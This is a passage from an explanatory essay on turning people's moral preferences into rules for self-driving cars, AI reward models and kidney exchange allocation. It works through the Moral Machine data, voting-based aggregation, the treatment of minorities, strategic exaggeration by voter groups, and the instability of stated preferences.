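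The answers people choose may also be a poor guide to what will anger them. Awad and colleagues predict a strong backlash when a self-driving car sacrifices children. But according to Paulo and colleagues, Julian De Freitas and Mina Cikara found in experiments that people are more outraged when a car deliberately kills members of a particular group, even one they don't favour, than when it chooses at random. A government that mainly wanted to avoid outrage might pick an impartial rule even though most people, asked to choose, would save the child.

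### From what people prefer to what is right

Even if the figures described the world's preferences exactly, a government would still need a reason to act on them. In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, Awad and colleagues say that policy experts, rather than referendums, should settle ethical tradeoffs. Like Bonnefon and colleagues, they do not rest their case on the majority being right. They suggest that experts who cannot agree may use public preferences to break the tie, and that experts who reject a popular preference can use the data to prepare for objections and explain their decision. Germany's ban on distinguishing victims by age, which conflicts with the visitors' choices, would be an example of the second use.

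The country comparisons give a further reason for caution. Respondents in more unequal countries favoured people of higher status more strongly, and the preference for sparing women was stronger where women's health and survival prospects were better. If a preference reflects how a society already treats people, programming it into cars would extend that treatment, and the preference's popularity wouldn't justify doing so. Bigman and Gray argue that a similar website might well find racial bias in millions of choices, and that nobody would consider this a reason to program the bias into cars.

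This argument means that someone has to examine each preference and the reasons behind it. It doesn't show that experts should ignore the public, because ethicists' intuitions have causes too. *Goodness behind a wheel*, a study of moral judgment in realistic traffic simulations, describes a "hybrid" approach of this kind, which combines laypeople's intuitions with expert judgment.

Researchers can start treating people's preferences as a standard without noticing. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) presents language models with 10,000 scenes in the style of the Moral Machine, calculates the same nine effects for each model, and measures how far they are from the human ones. A model that matched people on eight factors but ignored age would be 0.49 away from them, so it would appear less aligned with human preferences than a model that favoured the young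 exactly as much as the website's visitors did. A model that ignored sex and status would also appear less aligned, though most people choose to ignore them when they have the option.

### Judging as an observer

The question on the website was "What should the self-driving car do?" Users answered as observers. They were not in the car or on the crossing, knew none of the characters, and had nothing at stake. Their answers concerned what any such car ought to do, which is a sensible way to ask about a common rule. But in the surveys from 2015, people praised one rule and preferred to buy a car that followed another, and the Moral Machine did not include a question about which car users would buy.

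The Moral Machine's results therefore cannot distinguish a population that would act on its judgments from one that would not. The website would collect identical data from two countries where every respondent spares the larger group in every scene, even if everyone in one country then bought a casualty-minimising car and everyone in the other bought one that protects its own passengers.

Only one of the nine factors, whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, relates to self-protection. The preference on it was weak, and it was the one that changed when the researchers reweighted the American sample. Even a strong preference for pedestrians would not have shown how people weigh their own safety, because the passengers in the pictures were strangers.

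Critics object that what people say they would do differs from what they do in an emergency. Awad and colleagues answer that drivers' reflexes don't matter when engineers can program a car in advance. But people also think before buying a car, so this answer does not help with compliance. In their reply to Bigman and Gray, the researchers concede that they could only collect stated preferences, since nobody could yet observe what consumers would buy.

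The data can still help to predict where a rule would meet resistance. Respondents in Singapore and the Netherlands have a stronger than average preference for sparing people who cross legally, while those in the United States, Britain and Sweden have a weaker one. Awad and colleagues expect that a rule favouring law-abiding pedestrians over jaywalkers would be widely accepted in Singapore and the Netherlands and might cause anger in the other three countries. Such anger could lead to ethical opt-outs, but it is a reaction to a rule that applies to everyone and does not show which car people would buy for themselves.

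Learning what others think might sway conditional cooperators, and the comparison with other users at the end of each session offers a way to check whether it at least changes people's opinions. Awad and colleagues worried that users might change their answers after seeing the comparison, so they repeated the analysis with only each user's first completed session. The results were much the same. The test is rough because the full data also included those first sessions, but it gives no sign that learning the average opinion changed people's opinions much.

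The answers also date from before self-driving cars had faced such dilemmas on the road. Awad and colleagues expect that preferences may shift once a self-driving car has killed an identifiable person, and they offer their results as a baseline for measuring the change. To also learn about compliance, a new version of the website would have to ask visitors which of two cars they would buy for themselves, then ask again after telling them how many other people had bought the one that minimises casualties.

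## An algorithm that votes for 1.3 million people

The Moral Machine recorded how people judge crashes. Some of its makers, including Rahwan, then built a program that could use those judgments to decide what a car should do. They used 18,254,285 pairwise comparisons from 1,303,778 visitors, a little under half of the data that Awad and colleagues later reported. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) argue in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* that a machine can make ethical decisions even though ethicists disagree about the right principles, because it can combine people's opinions instead.

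They reserve the program, which they revised in 2018, for cases where the car has no technical way left to avoid the dilemma and the law does not dictate what to do. Legislators could add rules over time, and the vote would cover the cases those rules left open.

The researchers first collect pairwise comparisons from many people, then learn a model of each person's preferences and merge these models into one. When a dilemma arises, the car uses the merged model to work out how the population would rank the options, and applies a voting rule to choose one. The researchers merge the models in advance because a car with failed brakes would not have time to run 1.3 million separate models.

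### From answers to weights

Each alternative is one possible outcome of the crash, and 23 numbers describe it. One shows whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, and another whether they are crossing legally. Twenty more count the victims of each type, such as girls, male athletes or dogs, and the last gives the total. Each voter has a weight β for every feature, and her average utility for an outcome *x* is the weighted sum

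μ*x* = β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + … + β₂₃*x*₂₃.

People don't always answer consistently, so the model adds noise. Each time a voter considers an outcome, her utility for it varies around μ*x* according to a normal distribution with variance 1/2. The noise is independent for each outcome, so the difference between two utilities has a variance of 1, and the chance that she prefers *x* to *y* is

Φ(μ*x* − μ*y*),

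where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. If the two averages are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. A lead of one point raises it to 84 per cent, and a lead of two points to 98.

A computer then finds the weights that make the voter's answers most probable. The researchers merge the models by averaging each weight across all voters.

Here is an invented example with three voters and two features, the number of adults killed and the number of children killed. A car can hit either one child or two adults. All weights are negative because nobody wants anyone to die.

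| Voter | Weight per adult killed | Weight per child killed | Utility if the child dies | Utility if the two adults die | Chance of choosing to hit the child |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −1.0 | 66% |
| Ben | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −1.0 | 58% |
| Clara | −0.2 | −1.9 | −1.9 | −0.4 | 7% |
| **Merged model** | **−0.4** | **−1.1** | **−1.1** | **−0.8** | **38%** |

In the merged model, the two adults' deaths have the higher utility, so the car hits the adults. Anna and Ben would have won a vote two to one, but Clara's weights differ from theirs much more than theirs differ from each other, and they shift the average enough to give her preferred outcome.

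Nobody asked Clara how strongly she felt, so this may be a less reasonable way to respect strong feelings than it looks. The model uses only her choices, and it gives more weight to people who choose more consistently. Someone who spares the child every time counts for more than someone who does so two times in three, whether the second person is careless or finds the question hard.

### Why the voting rule stops mattering

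Different voting rules can produce different winners from the same votes. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options.

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
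| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, and C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. B wins under a third rule, ranked pairs. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and ranked pairs resolves this cycle by ignoring the narrowest majority, the one for A over B.

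An engineer with such a result would have to pick a rule and defend it. Noothigattu and colleagues show that their model makes this unnecessary, using a relation they call swap-dominance. To test for it, take each possible ranking with option *a* ahead of option *b* and exchange the two. If the exchange never produces a ranking that more voters support, *a* swap-dominates *b*. Among the 23 voters, A does not swap-dominate B, because only four rank the options A, C, B, while nine rank them B, C, A.

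The merged model always passes because every option has the same amount of noise. If *a* has a higher average utility than *b*, any ranking with *a* above *b* is therefore at least as likely as the same ranking with the two swapped. The theorem then covers every voting rule that is anonymous (it ignores who cast which vote), neutral (it treats all options alike) and monotonic (moving an option up in someone's ranking never hurts it). Under any such rule, the option with the highest average utility wins or ties for first place. The Borda count, plurality voting and most other familiar rules qualify, so the car only has to compute a weighted sum for each option and choose the one with the largest.

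Under the merged model, the Borda count also cannot change its winner when losing options become unavailable. Without the model, it can. Suppose half of the voters rank five options X, U, V, Y, W and the other half rank them Y, W, X, U, V. X wins the Borda count, but if U and V become impossible, Y wins. A car that decided in this way might hit different people depending on whether another manoeuvre, which it would never have chosen, was available.

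These results depend on the assumption that a single set of weights plus random noise can represent the whole population. A circle like the one among the 23 voters cannot occur in the merged model, because if *a* has a higher average than *b*, and *b* than *c*, then *a* also beats *c*. Averaging the weights removes the disagreements that cause voting rules to diverge. In the example with Anna, Ben and Clara, all the familiar rules would spare the child if applied to the merged model, but would hit the child if applied to what each person prefers on balance. The ethically important choice is therefore how to merge the models, which the theorem doesn't address.

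Noothigattu and colleagues suggest that a few models might summarise the voters more accurately than one. The models could then represent both camps in a divided population. But their theorem would no longer apply, and someone would again have to choose a voting rule.

### What the accuracy tests measured

To test the learning step, the researchers simulated voters with known weights, generated answers from those weights, and checked whether the learned weights gave the same winner among five options as the true ones. With 20 voters, 10 features and 30 comparisons per voter, the winners matched in 84.3 per cent of cases. With 100 comparisons per voter, they matched in 92.4 per cent.

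Moral Machine visitors gave only about 14 answers each, too few to determine the weights of the model's 23 features. When the researchers raised the number of features in their simulation from 10 to 20, accuracy with 30 comparisons fell to 74.6 per cent. But with 10 features, doubling the number of voters from 20 to 40 raised accuracy from 84.3 to 89.3 per cent, because errors in individual models partly cancel out. Across 1.3 million voters, random errors should matter little, but averaging doesn't remove mistakes that many people share.

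The test on the real data covered only the merging step. For 3,000 dilemmas, the researchers compared the merged model's choice with the result of a Borda count over the voters' individual models, which they estimated by sampling. The two agreed in 98.2 per cent of dilemmas with two options and 95.1 per cent of those with ten.

These figures show that the merged model summarizes the individual models well, but not how often it matches what the 1.3 million people would decide together. Nobody knows that, because the visitors never voted on the same dilemmas; each saw a handful of scenes out of millions.

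The test would also have counted the decision about Anna, Ben and Clara as correct. Their chances of choosing to hit the child are 66, 58 and 7 per cent, which average 43 per cent, so the comparison method spares the child too. It splits Ben's vote 58 to 42, whereas a ballot would count his slight preference as a full vote for hitting the child. A better test would put a few hundred new dilemmas to a large random sample of people and compare the majority's choices with the program's.

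Noothigattu and colleagues also note that visitors may have been poorly informed or hasty, question whether a car should consider sex or profession at all, and point out that the features leave out probabilities and degrees of harm. They report better results from a food charity in Pittsburgh, where a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff compared organisations that could receive donations. Many answered as many as 100 questions, and the models predicted their choices with about 90 per cent accuracy. Unlike most visitors to the Moral Machine, these participants knew the subject well and would be affected by the decisions.

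### A minority with less than its share

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examines what averaging does to a minority. In its model, a population has two groups, and everyone within a group has the same weights. Each group's weights are represented as an arrow of length one, and the angle between the two arrows shows how much the groups disagree. If dilemmas are spread evenly in all directions, groups whose arrows are 60 degrees apart disagree on a third of the dilemmas (60/180).

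The averaged arrow lies between the two groups' arrows. The share of disputed dilemmas that the minority wins is the angle between the averaged arrow and the majority's arrow, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows. The table shows this share for minorities of three sizes when everybody reports honestly.

| Dilemmas on which the groups disagree | Minority of 10% wins | Minority of 30% wins | Minority of 40% wins |
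|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 8.7% | 28% | 39% |
| Half | 7.0% | 26% | 37% |
| Two thirds | 4.8% | 21% | 34% |
| Five sixths | 2.3% | 13% | 26% |

The minority always wins less than its share, and the shortfall grows as it disagrees more with the majority. Where the groups want opposite things, their weights partly cancel, and the result mostly favors the majority. A minority that disagrees with the majority on nearly everything has almost no influence, though it has the most to lose.

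In this model, the minority would lose every dispute under a simple majority vote on each dilemma. Averaging lets it win some, but giving every voter equal weight does not mean that a group of 30 per cent will prevail in about 30 per cent of disputes.

### What happens when groups exaggerate

So far everyone has reported honestly. Suppose the majority, 70 per cent of the population, cares only about saving more lives, while the minority also wants to spare people who cross legally. The table gives each group's weights for lives and for legality, in that order. The groups disagree on a third of dilemmas.

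| | Majority reports | Minority reports | Average | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 1, 0 | 0.50, 0.87 | 0.85, 0.26 | 28% |
| Only the minority exaggerates | 1, 0 | −0.43, 0.90 | 0.57, 0.27 | 42% |
| Each responds to the other | 0.90, −0.43 | 0, 1 | 0.63, 0 | 0% |

In the second row, the minority falsely claims that it would rather save fewer lives, which pulls the average closer to its real view. The majority can respond by pretending to favour jaywalkers. In the last row, neither group can do better by changing its report, and the average matches the majority's true weights exactly.

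Feffer and colleagues prove that this happens whenever such a stable pair of reports exists, because the majority can always cancel whatever the minority says. If the groups are close in size and almost entirely opposed, there is no stable pair, and each side keeps finding a reason to revise its answers. With a minority of 45 per cent, this begins when the groups disagree on about 70 per cent of dilemmas.

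In the model, groups report their weights directly, whereas visitors to the Moral Machine chose between pictures. Visitors could still exaggerate by choosing as if only one feature mattered, for example by always sparing a child even if five adults would die. They had little reason to, since no car would follow their answers. If a regulator announced that the next round of answers would set the rule for every car, campaign groups could tell their supporters how to answer. A single voter would lose nothing by exaggerating, though she would barely change an average over 1.3 million voters.

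In this model, the majority is better off when everyone exaggerates and only the minority loses, so the groups do not face a social dilemma. A dilemma arises if the groups are equally large and care about different things. Suppose each group can report weights from −3 to 3, and cars adopt a priority if its average weight is positive. If the average is zero, the regulator tosses a coin. One group wants priority for children (3) and mildly opposes priority for people who cross legally (−1). The other strongly wants priority for people who cross legally (3) and mildly opposes priority for children (−1). Each group gains 3 points if it gets its way on the priority it cares about most, and 1 point if it gets its way on the other.

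If both groups are honest, each priority has an average weight of 1, so cars adopt both priorities and each group earns 3 points. If only the first group exaggerates, reporting −3 for legality, the average for legality drops to zero and a coin flip determines whether cars adopt it. The first group then expects 3.5 points and the second 1.5. If both groups exaggerate, coin flips determine both priorities. The table gives the first group's points, then the second's.

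| | Second group is honest | Second group exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| **First group is honest** | 3, 3 | 1.5, 3.5 |
| **First group exaggerates** | 3.5, 1.5 | 2, 2 |

Each group earns half a point more by exaggerating, whatever the other group does. But when both exaggerate, each gets 2 points instead of the 3 it would get if both were honest. Both would sign an agreement to answer honestly, but neither would have a selfish reason to keep it. The agreement would also be harder to enforce than a rule about cars, because an auditor can test a crash program but can't check whether someone minds jaywalking as much as she says.

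With a split of 60 to 40, honest reports would still give each group 3 points. But if everyone exaggerated, the larger group would win both questions and earn 4 points, while the smaller group would earn none, so the larger group would have no reason to agree to be honest. Preference data may therefore be most trustworthy where no group expects to always be in the majority.

### Remedies and their costs

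One way to remove the incentive is to pick a voter at random and follow her preferences. Feffer and colleagues note that nobody gains by misreporting, since her answers might be the ones used. A minority of 30 per cent would prevail in 30 per cent of disputes, on average over many draws. But the method ignores everybody except the person drawn, who might hold views that almost all others find appalling. With a single draw for all cars, the minority would win either every dispute or none. A new draw for each crash would be proportional over time, but nobody could predict what a given car would do.

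Random selection also loses the benefit of compromise. In the example with two equal groups, each group has a 50% chance of getting its way on both questions, which is worth 2 points on average. People would answer honestly but be no better off than if everyone had exaggerated.

Using medians avoids the need for a lottery. Conitzer and colleagues describe three people rating a chatbot's answer from 0 to 10. Two give it a 6, and the third thinks it deserves a 3. The average is 5, and she can pull it down to 4 by reporting 0. The median is 6 whatever she reports, so she has no reason to lie. A designer could apply the same idea to cars by taking the median of each weight instead of the average. No single voter could then gain by exaggerating, though groups acting together sometimes could.

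If 70 per cent of voters have identical weights, every median equals the majority's weight, so the minority loses every dispute even when everyone is honest. Averaging lets the minority win some disputes, as long as the majority doesn't respond strategically.

A third approach leaves the vote as it is but sets limits it cannot override. The design by Noothigattu and colleagues allows this because the law takes precedence over the vote. A legislature could, for instance, forbid cars to consider a victim's sex, whatever weight the voters gave it. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) propose something similar for AI systems in general. The people affected would set minimum requirements before development begins, such as a limit on bias in software that filters job applications, and developers could deploy the system only if it met them.

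How much this protects a minority depends on how people set the minimum. Bachmann and colleagues suggest using medians for numerical thresholds, to limit the effect of outliers and strategic voting. If 30 per cent of people demand an error rate below 1 per cent and the rest accept 5 per cent, the median threshold is 5 per cent, which doesn't protect the minority. Giving every group a veto would protect everyone but could block useful systems. Groups might also exaggerate what they need protected, unless each has to choose only a few things to protect.

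| Method | Does exaggeration pay? | Disputes won by a minority of 30% | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the weights | Yes | 13–28% in the cases above if all are honest, none in a stable outcome | Rewards false reports |
| Random voter | No | 30% over many draws | One person's views decide |
| Median of each weight | Not for a single voter | None | Minority has no influence |
| Protected minimum, then average | Yes, on everything unprotected | At least those the minimum covers | Someone must choose what to protect |

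A government could reasonably combine protected minimums with averaging as long as people have little reason to exaggerate. If campaigns began to organise the voting, medians would be safer for questions the minimums don't settle, provided the minimums covered what minorities most need. Feffer and colleagues doubt that any formula is enough and want people with conflicting values to debate them as well. Debate can change what people want or show a majority how its rule harms others, but people would still have an incentive to exaggerate in the vote that follows.

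### The same questions in training chatbots

Developers of chatbots also combine many people's judgments, usually without calling it voting. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a "reward model" learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. Conitzer and colleagues argue that this process needs social choice theory, the study of how groups turn conflicting preferences into decisions. They want developers to ask openly whose judgments count and what rule should combine them.

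The standard method already contains a voting rule. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that with unlimited data and a separate score for every answer, the reward model ranks answers exactly as a Borda count would. It therefore favours answers that are broadly acceptable over ones that some people love and others hate. Near-duplicate answers, which are common when a chatbot generates the candidates, can also distort the result. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer answer X to answer Y, and someone adds a slightly clumsier paraphrase of Y, which everyone ranks just below Y. Although nobody has changed their mind about X and Y, Y now wins by 140 Borda points to 120, because it gets a point from each of X's supporters for beating the paraphrase.

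Halpern and colleagues discuss a fix that gives less weight to answers in crowded regions, which requires someone to decide when two answers count as similar. They also describe maximal lotteries, which choose at random when majority preferences form a cycle, using probabilities that ensure no other option or mixture of options would beat the lottery on average. For the 23 voters, the lottery picks A with probability 3/11, B with probability 7/11, and C, the winner under the Borda count, with probability 1/11.

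Real reward models cannot score every answer separately. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies models whose scores, like those in the car system, are weighted sums of features. It proves that such a model can rank answer Y above answer X even if everyone prefers X. Training fits one set of weights to all the comparisons together, so it may get a unanimous one wrong to fit the others better.

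The system for cars avoids this failure because it models each voter separately before averaging. If every voter's weights favour *x* over *y*, so does their average. The system also passes a test that Bachmann and colleagues call participation, which requires that nobody get a worse result by taking part. A new voter adds her utilities to the totals, so one option can overtake another only if she prefers it. Both guarantees apply to the weights the computer has learned for each voter, and 14 answers may not be enough to determine those weights well.

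Two recent papers address reward models' failure to respect unanimous preferences. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that produces fewer violations than the standard method. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) shows that weighted-sum models respect unanimous preferences if the comparisons are spread evenly in all directions and the differences between answers are equally large. Real comparisons rarely meet these conditions, but developers could consider them when choosing which pairs to show people.

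Exaggeration is a problem here too. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes learning a separate model for each person and taking medians. The method is only approximately proof against false reports, partly because each person's model is an estimate.

Bachmann and colleagues would extend collective choice well beyond training, from the decision whether to build a system to the data it uses once it is running. They also want to measure how well a system serves the people affected. An auditor could compare its outputs with and without their input and count how often the input made the result worse by their own standards. The auditor could also check, over a longer period, whether a group's share of influence over decisions is at least as large as its share of the population. On this measure, the averaging system would fall short in every case in the table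 for honest minorities.

Conitzer and colleagues expect systems built on collective input to be fairer, make fewer factual mistakes and win broader acceptance. Acceptance might reduce ethical opt-outs, but they offer no evidence on whether people comply more readily with a rule they helped choose.

Conitzer and colleagues also consider building several AI systems when people disagree deeply, so that each group gets one that reflects its own values. They warn that these systems could conflict with each other. The idea may still work well for chatbots, since one person's chatbot often affects few others. With cars, a minority would no longer be subject to the majority's weights, but people who could choose among several programs could also choose the one that puts its passengers first.

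## Kidney allocation: preferences in a working medical system

Software already helps to decide which patients get a kidney. Many patients have a relative or friend who is willing to donate, but whose kidney their body would reject. In a kidney exchange, also called paired kidney donation, these patients trade donors. If Maria's husband can give to Tom and Tom's sister can give to Maria, both patients get a transplant. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) lists the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands among the countries that use algorithms to find these trades.

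### Cycles, chains and priority points

Maria and Tom's trade is a cycle of two pairs. In a longer cycle, each donor gives to the next patient, and the last donor gives to the first patient. Exchanges usually limit cycles to two, three or four pairs because all the operations must happen at the same time. Otherwise a donor could back out once her own patient had a new kidney. A chain begins with an altruistic donor, who gives a kidney without asking for one in return. The recipient's own donor gives to another patient, and so on.

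Each pair can take part in only one trade, so choosing one trade often rules out another. The algorithm searches for the set of cycles and chains with the highest total value, a problem too complex for people to solve by hand. If every transplant counts the same, this is the set that helps the most patients. Many exchanges also give priority points to certain patients. Bonnefon and colleagues compare some of the points used by two American programmes, the Alliance for Paired Kidney Donation (APKD) and the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN). The figures predate a 2016 update, so they don't show how these programmes rank patients today.

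| Reason for priority | APKD points | OPTN points |
|---|---|---|
| No mismatched antigens between donor and patient | 6 | 200 |
| Patient is immunised against at least 80% of donors | 10 | 125 |
| Patient is immunised against at least 50% of donors | 6 | 0 |
| Same transplant centre as the donor | 3 | 25 |
| Same region as the donor | 0 | 25 |
| Aged 5 or under | 4 | 100 |
| Aged 17 or under | 2 | 100 |
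| Patient once donated an organ | 6 | 150 |

The scales differ, so points can only be compared within a column. Suppose a kidney could go to a 17-year-old far away or to an adult at the donor's own centre. On these criteria, the APKD gave the adult more points, 3 to 2, while the OPTN gave the teenager more, 100 to 25. The APKD also put a patient who cannot accept a kidney from 80 per cent of donors ahead of a former donor, by 10 points to 6, while the OPTN put the former donor first, by 150 to 125.

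Some of the cut-offs are hard to defend. A patient immunised against 80 per cent of donors got far more OPTN points than one at 75 per cent, but no more than one at 98 per cent, who was much harder to match. Bonnefon and colleagues think laypeople can judge such rules directly, without the simplified scenarios that researchers needed for self-driving cars.

### Learning the weights from 289 people

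Committees often set these weights ad hoc. Freedman and colleagues tried to learn them from the public. They first asked 100 people online to name four traits an allocation policy should consider and four it should ignore. Eighty answers were for considering age and ten were against, though the instructions had mentioned age as an example. Behaviour that affects health came second and general health third. Only 18 answers were for considering whether a patient has dependents.

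Another 289 people then compared hypothetical patients who differed on the three most popular traits. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day before the diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. This gives eight types of patient and 28 possible pairs, and every participant judged all of them.

The researchers pooled the answers into one score *p* for each type, whereas the voting system for cars averaged models of individual voters. The scores are set so that the chance of a participant preferring type *i* to type *j* is as close as possible to

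*p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ).

| Age | Drinking | Other health problems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | None | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | Frequent | None | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | None | 0.070 |
| 30 | Frequent | Cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | Cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | Frequent | None | 0.011 |
| 70 | Frequent | Cancer in remission | 0.003 |

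The program uses the scores only to break ties. It first finds the largest number of patients the exchange can help. It then picks the solution with the highest total score among those that help that many patients.

Suppose Maria can trade with either Tom or Ruth, but not with both. Two patients get a kidney either way. Tom is 30 and drank heavily, while Ruth is 70 and rarely drank. Both are otherwise healthy. The program picks Tom because his score is higher (0.103, compared with 0.070 for Ruth). If a fourth patient, Omar, could join a three-way trade with Maria and Ruth but not with Maria and Tom, the program would choose the three-way trade, because it puts the number of transplants ahead of the scores.

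Under the formula, only about 60 per cent of participants would prefer Tom to Ruth, but the program favours Tom's type every time such a tie arises. Freedman and colleagues simulated five years of daily matching 20 times, and about 62 per cent of pairs found a match whether or not the program used the scores. Without the scores, each type of patient had roughly that chance, but with them the top type found a match nearly twice as often as the bottom type. The scores mainly affected pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB.

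### What a 90 per cent preference means

If 90 per cent of people prefer one patient to another, the formula gives the first patient nine times the score. This ratio reflects how many people prefer her but not how strongly, so it doesn't show that saving her is nine times as valuable. Nine people in ten might favour a patient who had three drinks a week over one who had four, even if they all thought the difference hardly mattered.

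Confusing the two would be dangerous if a program weighed scores against numbers of patients. The seven lower scores in the table add up to 0.48, less than half the top score. A program that maximised the total score would therefore save one healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank rather than seven other patients, one of each remaining type. Participants never compared one patient with several, so Freedman and colleagues don't use the scores for such decisions.

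The size of the scores can still matter within a tie. Suppose one solution helps a patient of the top type and one of the bottom type, while another helps one patient each of the second and third types. The first solution wins by 1.003 to 0.339. Freedman and colleagues also tried scores that keep the same order but fall in small equal steps from 1 to 0.993, which makes the second solution win by 1.997 to 1.993. In the simulations, though, the two sets of scores led to very similar results for each type of patient, so the order seems to matter much more than the exact numbers.

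### Asking the same people twice

The order is only useful if people would give the same answers next week. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose between two kidney patients 60 times per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, in a shuffled layout that made them harder to recognise. The analysis covers 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second. Participants changed their answers at most about 1 per cent of the time on pairs where almost everyone agreed, but on pairs that divided them, 10 to 15 per cent of a person's answers differed from their most common choice (the abstract gives a range of 10 to 18). Only 5 of the 52 people in the second study gave consistent answers on all six repeated pairs.

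Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise in *Moral Change or Noise?* with 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions. Participants changed their answers 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, depending on the pair, and more often when the pair involved several tradeoffs. Boerstler and colleagues cite an earlier study of dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, which are closer to the car scenarios. In that study, 8 to 20 per cent of participants reversed their verdict.

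These rates reflect more inconsistency than they seem to. Someone who departs from their usual choice 20 per cent of the time will contradict themselves nearly a third of the time when asked the same question twice (2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32). In the larger study, even a person who tossed a coin for every answer would depart from their usual choice only 34 to 38 per cent of the time, because one option usually comes out ahead by chance over six to ten answers.

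Haste doesn't seem to explain why people changed their answers. In the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice (13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 for one pair of patients). They wavered most when their other answers suggested that they valued the two patients about equally. The choice still matters to the patients, even though a participant may not mind which one she picks. For the pair with the response times above, only 53 per cent of all answers favoured one patient, so the same 52 people might have favoured the other on another day.

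Some changes may be improvements. Keswani and colleagues found that many of the more consistent participants relied on fewer traits as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, in which case a designer should trust their early answers, or they may have worked out what they cared about, in which case the later ones are better. Their choices alone don't show which happened. Still, models trained on participants' answers were less accurate when those answers were unstable, with an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable.

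In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans to learn the reasons behind people's choices. Participants imagined serving as a community member on a hospital committee. They named the traits they thought should count, chose between the patients in each of three pairs while explaining their reasoning, and discussed the use of AI. Four changed their opinions during the interview. One had said that a patient's ability to work shouldn't matter, but then used it as a sign of quality of life. Six expressed uncertainty about their judgments.

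Ten of the 20 participants interviewed used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum misses. One counted whether a patient had dependents but not how many, because they thought the suffering would be enormous whether one child or two lost a parent. Twenty interviews are too few to show how common such reasoning is, but they show that people can change an answer because they thought of a new reason, not only because they weren't paying attention.

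### People who would rather toss a coin

Most of these surveys force people to choose a patient. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) asked two groups the same 15 questions about who should get a kidney. One group of 60 people had to choose a patient, while the other group of 62 could also choose to toss a coin. The second group chose the coin in 30 per cent of their answers.

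Researchers often assume that an undecided person sees the two patients as equal. If so, counting each coin toss as half a vote for each patient should give the same result as forcing people to choose.

| How the answers count | Share for the more popular patient |
|---|---|
| Everyone has to choose | 83% |
| Each coin toss is half a vote for each patient | 77% |
| Coin tosses don't count | 89% |

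Neither method gives the right figure. In a second survey, no single explanation of indecision fitted everyone. Some people's answers fitted a model in which they tossed the coin because the patients were too similar, and other people's fitted a model in which they tossed it because both patients had strong claims. McElfresh and colleagues add that people may want to avoid a difficult decision, or responsibility for it.

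They also found that when two patients differed only in having three or four drinks a week, participants overwhelmingly chose the lighter drinker if they had to choose, but most preferred to toss a coin when that was an option. As with the Moral Machine, which also lacked a third option, forcing a choice produced a preference that many people would rather not act on. An exchange that followed the forced-choice results would favour the lighter drinker in every tie, while one that followed the results with a coin toss would hold a lottery. Under the standard algorithm, by contrast, the winner of a tie depends on technical details of the software.

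### Why better-chosen questions can fail

People tire of answering questions, so researchers want to learn as much as possible from each one. In active learning, a program uses a person's earlier answers to choose the next comparison. If someone has preferred younger patients several times, the program would learn little from another easy question about age, so it chooses a pair of patients for which it can't yet predict their answer.

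Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested this on simulated people whose true preferences they knew. They compared two active methods with randomly chosen questions, using up to 50 comparisons. Both active methods did better as long as preferences stayed the same. When preferences changed after 20 or 30 answers and patients had ten traits, the active methods often did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse, because they kept building on outdated answers. With five traits, the better active method often recovered within 20 questions.

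Active learning also lost much of its advantage when the simulated people followed if-then rules but the program assumed a weighted sum. The interviews suggest that many real people use such rules. Noise was less of a problem when it affected only the final answer than when it changed the weights from question to question.

A program learning people's preferences learns most from close calls, but Boerstler and colleagues saw people give inconsistent answers to these questions. A survey designer could repeat some of them on another day, though this would use up part of the time that active learning was meant to save.

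### What donors and hospitals can hold back

Most people in these surveys were neither patients nor donors. Unlike car buyers, they could not support one rule and then buy a different one for themselves, so they had less reason to exempt themselves. Patients don't control the algorithm either, but an exchange still depends on people and institutions that can refuse to take part.

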